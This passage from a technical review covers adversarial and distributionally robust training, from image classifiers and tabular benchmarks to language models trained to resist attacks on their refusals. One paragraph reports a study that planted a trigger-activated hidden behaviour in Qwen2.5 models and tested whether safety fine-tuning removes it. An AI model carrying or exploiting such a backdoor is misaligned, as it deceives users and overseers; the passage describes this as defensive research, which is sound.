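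The set of permitted images depends on how distance is measured. A limit of 8/255 per coordinate allows a CIFAR-10 image to move a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 is much smaller than that, but it lets an attacker change a single coordinate by 0.5, about 16 times the per-coordinate limit, so neither set contains the other. The table shows how networks trained only with a per-coordinate limit performed under other limits. The Euclidean limit is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet, and the last column shows results when the sum of all changes is limited to 75.

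| Network | Per-coordinate limit (trained) | Euclidean limit | Limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, no synthetic data | 55.3% | 62.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 70.7% | 69.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 of Huang and colleagues | 72.0% | 73.7% | – |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million synthetic images | 54.3% | 43.5% | – |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 4 million synthetic images | 54.9% | 50.8% | – |
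| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-g/14 of Wang, Li and colleagues | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Much of the protection transfers, and larger-scale training improved it under all three limits. Training for the limit used in the test still works better. In Bunzel's comparison, the 20 CIFAR-10 networks trained for the Euclidean limit averaged 76.4% under it, above the best transferred result in the table. Architecture also affects transfer. The two medium-sized ImageNet networks are almost equal under the limit they trained with but 7 points apart under the Euclidean one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports that replacing a transformer's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions improves robustness to unseen limits more than to the trained one.

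These three limits all describe small numerical changes to pixels. According to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), a benchmark called MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended models more broadly, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst of these for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

### Why measured and certified robustness differ

Measured robust accuracy is the share of images on which particular attacks failed, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, because it counts only images for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction. If attacks break 25 images out of 100 and a proof covers 40, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 75%.

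Measured accuracy under attack has often been far too high. *Auto-ART* recounts that when the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, the original figures were commonly over 10 points too high. Some defences had made the gradients useless to an attack's search without making the network any safer. The maintainers of RobustBench invite stronger attacks, so the figures there could still fall.

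Robustness certificates get harder to obtain as dimension grows. Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions. If the winning class gets 99% of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with Euclidean length below 2.33σ can alter the result. To cover every change of up to 8/255 per coordinate to a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate must reach a distance of 1.74. This requires σ = 0.75, which is enough noise to hide most photographs. With σ = 0.25, the certificate reaches only 0.58.

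Repeated voting also adds a lot of computation to each prediction. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often either need a lot of computation at prediction time or do worse than adversarially trained networks under actual attacks. A user who needs a guarantee therefore has to accept a smaller one, while the 75% and 71% records are not guaranteed to hold against untried attacks.

### Natural shifts

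A photograph taken from an unusual angle is far from any training photograph in pixel distance, so adversarial training gives no guarantee about it and can even do harm. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and can classify images without training on the test's labels. TeCoA briefly fine-tunes an ordinary CLIP with adversarial training on ImageNet. The paper's own ΔCLIP uses adversarial training from the start, on web images. Among the test sets, ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions. The accuracies are for unattacked images.

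| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, no adversarial training | 75.5% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 68.9% |
| TeCoA, limit 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 80.1% | 47.6% |
| TeCoA, limit 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 74.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenCLIP, no adversarial training | 72.8% | 46.5% | 84.9% | 59.9% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 91.3% | 63.3% |

TeCoA with a perturbation limit of 4/255 is about as accurate as the original model on ImageNet but 51 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset would probably cause some of that loss even without attacks. But doubling the limit on the same photographs lowered accuracy by another 13 points, so the perturbations contributed too.

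ΔCLIP avoids most of the damage. It kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255, where an ordinary CLIP fell to zero, and it roughly matched or beat OpenCLIP on the shifted datasets. But ΔCLIP is larger than OpenCLIP and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training helps with natural shifts.

Ordinary large networks cope better with changes that nobody has optimised to fool them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged failure rates over random noise, masks, pasted objects, corrupted photographs and renditions, and found that the average fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This kind of robustness implies little about worst-case changes, as CLIP's fall to zero shows.

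### Language models

The inner loop of adversarial training cannot take small gradient steps from one text to another as it can with images, because a word either stays the same or changes into another word. Testing every single-token replacement is slow, because a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million of them, and each requires a run of the model.

However, a language model first turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers therefore apply the inner loop's search to the embeddings or to the numbers inside later layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests even when the search has perturbed these numbers, and they also train it on a second set of ordinary conversations to keep it useful. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, the search may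 move embeddings by up to 0.05.

Perturbing embeddings instead of pixels changes what the minimax objective means. With images, training and testing use the same set of permitted changes. A slightly perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, so no user could type it, and a real rewording may lie far outside the perturbation limit. Any protection against real text must therefore come from generalisation, and only experiments can measure how much protection that gives.

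*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a divergence ball to embedding-space training, so that one adversary perturbs the embeddings and another puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss. The method, WARDEN, substantially lowered the success rate of attacks on several models, while using about as much compute and losing about as much usefulness as earlier methods. Like other methods that reweight by loss, it handles wrong labels poorly. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute needed by updating only a small, low-rank part of the weights.

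Usefulness is harder to measure than clean accuracy. In the study with the 0.05 limit, another language model compares the trained model's answers with those of an older reference model. The score is how often it chooses the trained model's answers, corrected for length. To keep that score up, training stops reducing losses that are already low, which suggests that unrestrained training would make the models noticeably less helpful.

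Larger language models seem to need less adversarial training relative to their pretraining compute. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on text classifiers built from Pythia models. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would need about four times as much defensive compute, a smaller increase than in its pretraining compute. These are fairly small classifiers facing one kind of attack, and the recipe varied with model size. The study that produced the data also found that attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders using adversarial training did.

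As with images, the protection depends on what the search covers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour, set off by a trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and tried to remove it with ordinary safety fine-tuning. Training that included the trigger removed the behaviour within 256 examples, but training without it failed at four of the five sizes.

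*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at inference made vision-language models more robust, provided that their training had already prepared them to apply safety instructions to attacked inputs. Most of the models it tested were small. It also cites concurrent work in which longer reasoning increased the risk when attackers could see the reasoning or the model acted on its own.

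## Evidence from naturally occurring shifts and from large-scale language model training

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenters designed the shift and often trained the robust method against the same kind of shift they tested it on. Robust objectives have a much weaker record on benchmarks of natural shifts, which compare data from different hospitals, states or years.

### Recent tests on tables

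*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports one of the more favourable recent results. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many other tables that predict a new row by attending to labelled rows from the same table. The method clusters the network's internal representations of the training rows within each class, then applies group DRO with the clusters as groups. It adjusts only 8,320 parameters of the TabPFN-3 model (0.016% of the total), which control how much attention a new row gives each labelled row. In a simulation with two groups that each made up 45% of the data and two that each made up 5%, a typical row from a small group gave 23% of its attention to its own group before the adjustment and 56% after. Although the method used no group labels, average worst-group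 accuracy rose on ACS Income, a task of predicting from US census records whether a person earns more than a threshold, and across five other benchmarks. On those five, it was also substantially higher than for the other robust methods that worked without group labels.

Such models still lose performance under natural shifts when trained without a robust objective. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on up to three tasks. The probability that a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell by 0.003 to 0.060 when the data shifted. The paper also compares models trained on real tables with models trained on synthetic ones, but this comparison is unreliable because it counts Google's TabFM as trained on real tables, while the same paper describes TabFM's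 training data as synthetic.

A ranking measure can also miss part of the drop in performance. In an earlier benchmark, the accuracy of boosted trees fell by 22.6 points on HELOC, a loan-repayment task. A model may rank borrowers almost as well as before but misclassify many more of them, because its cut-off between good and bad risks no longer suits the new population.

### TableShift and WhyShift

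The loan task comes from TableShift, which Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. It contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, health care, education and public policy. Each task tests a model on a kind of case missing from its training data, such as hospital patients with another type of insurance or voters from another region. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, tried 100 settings for each, and chose among the settings by accuracy on held-out source data.

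No method consistently beat gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The robust methods, which included a chi-squared ball, CVaR and group DRO, tended to narrow the gap between source and target accuracy by lowering source accuracy rather than raising target accuracy.

This comparison is a little unfair to DRO, because the robust methods used plain neural networks while the strongest baselines were trees. Gardner and colleagues tried a few combinations of robust losses with better networks, but the results changed little. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes a larger analysis of 10,000 DRO models that varied the uncertainty set and the type of model together. The type of model mattered most, with trees performing much better, and the effect of the uncertainty set varied by task.

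In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a second benchmark, WhyShift, to find out what kind of change caused each loss of accuracy. They ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on census and traffic data. The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven main settings and fell behind in the other four.

To separate the causes of a loss, they compare source and target on inputs that both distributions produce. The density of these shared inputs is proportional to

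p_s(x)·p_t(x) / (p_s(x) + p_t(x))

which is high only where both densities are high. Reweighting source data to this distribution takes weights proportional to p_t(x)/(p_s(x) + p_t(x)). These lie between 0 and 1, so they avoid the enormous values that w(x) can reach. The method then measures the same model's loss on the shared inputs twice, with source labels and with target labels. The difference comes from the label rule, and the rest of the drop comes from the change in the inputs.

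The last column below shows how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy across all the configurations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and shift | Inputs | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of the drop due to the label rule | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 7 | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 9 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
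| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 21 | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 18 | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 47 | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 18 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 9 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues chose these seven to cover a range of shifts. They attribute most of the drop to the label rule in 80% of 169 source-target pairs. The 80% is only approximate, because another passage gives 87.2%, and the paper describes the 169 pairs both as all the pairs in its settings and as only those with a drop of more than 8 points.

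They attribute this to information missing from tables. A photograph usually contains whatever a person needs to label it, but a census record omits much of what determines someone's income. If the omitted factors differ between two states, people with identical records in those states will have different outcomes.

### Do the two benchmarks disagree?

Gardner and colleagues seem to have reached a different conclusion. In TableShift, accuracy fell more where the share of positive labels had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, but the drop had no clear relation to changes in the label rule.

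But a change in the share of positive labels can come from a new label rule. Suppose a population has two equal groups, in which 80% and 20% of people have high incomes, for an overall share of 50%. The overall share falls to 35% if the rates fall to 60% and 10%, which is a new label rule. It also falls to 35% if the rates stay the same and the richer group shrinks to a quarter of the population, which is a covariate shift. We therefore can't determine which change has occurred from the share of positive labels alone.

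The benchmarks also seem to differ in whether the best model on the source is the best on the target. Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 in TableShift, while several of the WhyShift R² values above are low. Much of this difference probably arises because TableShift's figure pools 15 tasks, and an easy task tends to give every model high accuracy on both source and target. Each R² in WhyShift compares models on a single shift, which is closer to the choice a practitioner faces.

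### From California to Puerto Rico

In the income task, a boosted-tree classifier trained on data from 20,000 Californians was correct for 81.7% of other Californians and 71.4% of Puerto Ricans. The change in the label rule accounts for 89% of this 10.3-point drop, or about 9.2 points. The remaining 1.1 points come from the change in inputs, the part that a density ratio describes.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the people whose outcomes had changed. They fitted one model to the Californian labels and another to the Puerto Rican ones, and used a small decision tree to find where the two disagreed most. The disagreement was greatest for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was the missing factor, because these jobs depend on communication and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish. After they added English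 proficiency from the census survey to the data, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 2.1 points.

A hypothetical example shows how one column can do this. Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, 70% of college-educated managers who speak English well earn over $50,000, compared with 20% of those who don't. If 90% of college-educated managers in California speak English well, but only 20% in Puerto Rico do, then 65% are high earners in California and 30% in Puerto Rico. A model without the language column predicts a high income for all of them, which is right 65% of the time in California and 30% in Puerto Rico. A model with the column can predict a high income only for those who speak English well, and this rule is right 71% of the time in California and 78% in Puerto Rico.

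Adding a column for English proficiency turns a change in the label rule into a covariate shift, since only the share of English speakers now differs. It also makes Californians and Puerto Ricans easier to tell apart, which reduces overlap. D'Amour and colleagues described the same tension in causal inference. The right column to add depends on the target, since English proficiency made no significant difference when the Californian model was applied to South Dakota.

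Adding 250 labelled examples of Puerto Ricans from the group the tree had picked out raised accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

### Why density ratios and RBA do not cover this

Importance weighting would make the Californian sample resemble Puerto Rico in age, education and occupation, but each person would keep a Californian label. The RBA classifier's adversary may choose any labels for Puerto Ricans that reproduce the Californian feature averages, and the true labels may not reproduce them. This limitation is inferred from RBA's definition, because neither benchmark tested RBA. It doesn't depend on dimension. The tasks in WhyShift have 7 to 47 inputs, roughly the range in which RBA had its best results on artificial shifts.

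A divergence ball covers changes in the label rule because the adversary reweights pairs of inputs and labels. If managers make up 10% of the source in the invented example, reducing the fraction of managers who are high earners from 65% to 30% requires a chi-squared radius of only 0.054. But the ball also contains every other reweighting within that radius, and the adversary picks the most harmful one.

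Namkoong reports this mismatch in real data, where the worst-case distributions did not resemble the target states. On the public-insurance task, Kullback–Leibler DRO improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states, as it is designed to do. Boosted trees trained on its worst-case distribution also did better in the worst state, but their overall accuracy across the target states fell a lot. Namkoong argues that designers should build uncertainty sets from observed shifts instead of choosing them for mathematical convenience.

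*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a DRO objective that allows separately for changes in the inputs and changes in how labels depend on them. Models trained with this objective predicted which customers would leave a company and which patients would die better than models trained with ERM. The paper warns that this advantage may disappear if the real shift is larger than expected from the differences between the training domains.

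Changes in the label rule are also hard for newer models. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), boosted trees beat an earlier version of TabPFN under both kinds of shift, and by a wider margin when the label rule changed.

### Tuning on target data

TableShift and the main WhyShift comparison chose every method's settings using source data. For the California-to-Puerto-Rico shift, Liu and colleagues also tried choosing them using labelled target data, and both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles improved substantially. Choosing settings by performance on the worst subgroup in the source data made no significant difference.

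Part of the gain comes from picking the best of each method's 200 configurations, because DRO's target accuracy varied a lot between them. If the accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 200 will be about 2.7 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it will be nearly 14 points above. A method whose accuracy varies more therefore gains more from a perfect choice of settings and loses more from a poor one.

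A practitioner with a few target labels can only approximate that choice. An accuracy of 75% measured on 32 labelled examples has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, although comparisons between models on the same examples are somewhat less noisy.

Those labels may be more useful for training. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 shifts between US states. They wrote each census record as a sentence, used a language model to turn it into 4,096 numbers, and trained a small network on them. They then adjusted the network with 32 labelled examples from the target state. On the public-insurance task, this raised performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 settings where the label rule changed most. On two of the three tasks, splitting 64 target labels evenly between tuning and training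 worked better than using all of them for tuning.

Even without the adjustment, the network scored best in 85% of the income settings that had a clear winner, compared with methods that included five kinds of DRO trained on the original columns. On public insurance the figure was only 45%. The approach greatly increases the number of inputs, which would make a density ratio harder to estimate, but it brings in outside knowledge about what the columns mean.

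### Hospitals and cameras

*WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard collection of naturally occurring shifts in images and text. Its tumour-detection task trains a network on tissue images from three hospitals and tests it on images from another hospital. A network trained with ERM correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% of images from the new one.

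| Task | What changes in the test | Score | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | F1, averaged over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Toxic online comments | Nothing new; the score is for the worst group | Accuracy in the worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% |

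Group DRO has a clear advantage only on the comments dataset, where it is evaluated on the same groups that were defined for training. On the hospital data, its guarantee covers any mixture of the training hospitals, so it does not extend to a new hospital with different staining and scanners.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) asked whether careful tuning changes such comparisons in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their DomainBed tests train on several kinds of image and hold out another as the target. Averaged over seven datasets, ERM scored 66.6% and group DRO 64.8% when settings were chosen on source data. With settings chosen on the target, the scores were 68.7% and 67.9%. On wildlife photographs from different camera locations, target tuning raised ERM from 46.1% to 53.0% and group DRO from 43.2% to 52.4%. In these results, using target labels to choose settings changed the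 scores more than switching between the two objectives did.

Only natural data can show which shifts occur and whether a designer's uncertainty set contains them. No experiment with artificial sampling could have revealed that a missing language column mattered more than the change in inputs. But a new hospital changes the patients, the equipment and perhaps the labelling at once, so we can't tell from a low score which change the method failed to handle. By contrast, an experimenter who samples on the inputs alone knows that the label rule is fixed and can vary one thing at a time. Natural tests also contain few independent shifts. The tumour task has thousands of test images but only one test hospital, and the methods might rank differently at another.

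### Weighting the sources of training text

Language models learn from a mixture of web pages, books, code and other kinds of text. *DoReMi*, by Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), used group DRO to choose how much of each kind to include. The uncertainty set contained every mixture of the 22 domains in the Pile, a public text collection, so the adversary controlled 21 free numbers.

DoReMi first trains a small reference model on the default mixture. It then trains a second small model while an adversary raises the weight of domains where that model does worse than the reference. Subtracting the reference loss adjusts for some text being harder to predict. Suppose the second model's losses are 3.0 on one domain and 1.5 on another, while the reference model's are 2.9 and 1.1. Plain group DRO would put more weight on the first domain, while DoReMi would put more on the second, where there is more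 left to learn. A large model then trains with the ordinary loss on a fixed mixture given by the average of the adversary's weights.

The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one 8 billion. General web pages made up 61% of the new mixture, up from 11% in the Pile's default mixture. Training on the new mixture raised average accuracy on a set of downstream tasks by 6.5 points and reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

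Later tests were less favourable to DoReMi. In *Aioli* (2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues found that no existing mixing method they tested, including DoReMi, consistently beat sampling equally from every domain. Some mixtures were up to 6.9 points worse in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *RegMix*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula to predict the best mixture for a model with a billion parameters. It matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the compute and without an adversary. DoReMi's gain over the Pile's defaults therefore shows that those defaults were poor, but not that a worst-case objective is the best way to replace them.

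### Robust reward learning and preference optimisation

After pretraining, developers adjust a language model using pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They can train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In either case, each pair contributes one loss, which a DRO method can reweight like any other.

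*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), learns a separate reward for each group of users and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. In tests on models including the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, it reported win rates over 16% higher on average than training with a single reward, and over 33% higher for minority groups. Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO directly to preference losses. In their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and survey answers from several countries, the worst-off country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under the non-robust versions.

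Other work uses a ball around the distribution of preference pairs. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one preference collection and tested them on others. Robust training improved the models' accuracy on average, most clearly on reasoning.

The word "robust" covers opposite objectives here too. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), by Wu, Xie and colleagues, presents Dr. DPO, which they tested against DPO on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. It replaces the average loss with

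−β · log [average of exp(−ℓᵢ/β)]

which gives less weight to pairs with high losses. Suppose three pairs have a loss of 0.2, and a fourth, which someone has mislabelled, has a loss of 2.2. With β = 1, the fourth pair carries 4% of the weight in Dr. DPO, compared with 25% in ordinary DPO and 71% under the pessimistic Kullback–Leibler adversary. Dr. DPO therefore did better than DPO when some of the labels were wrong, but it offers no protection to a minority whose preferences the model fits badly.

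The adversaries in these methods choose the shares of a few domains or user groups, or the weights on a list of losses. They don't search for the worst possible text, so the number of possible sentences doesn't make the inner problem harder. Adversarial training on embeddings, by contrast, does search a high-dimensional space. The evidence is closer to a designed test than to observation, because the experimenters usually chose the groups, simulated the users or flipped the labels.

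### Use in released models

Li and colleagues list published uses of DRO in language-model pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning and alignment. The clearest example with publicly released models comes from a university group. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia and colleagues (2023) cut a 7-billion-parameter model down to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters, then continued training the smaller models with a rule adapted from DoReMi. The rule raised the share of training data from any domain whose loss was above a target value.

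No comparable public evidence exists for the leading commercial models. Google researchers helped develop DoReMi, but the paper describes only experimental models. Companies now publish little about how they mix their data or train their reward models, so some may use such objectives without saying so.
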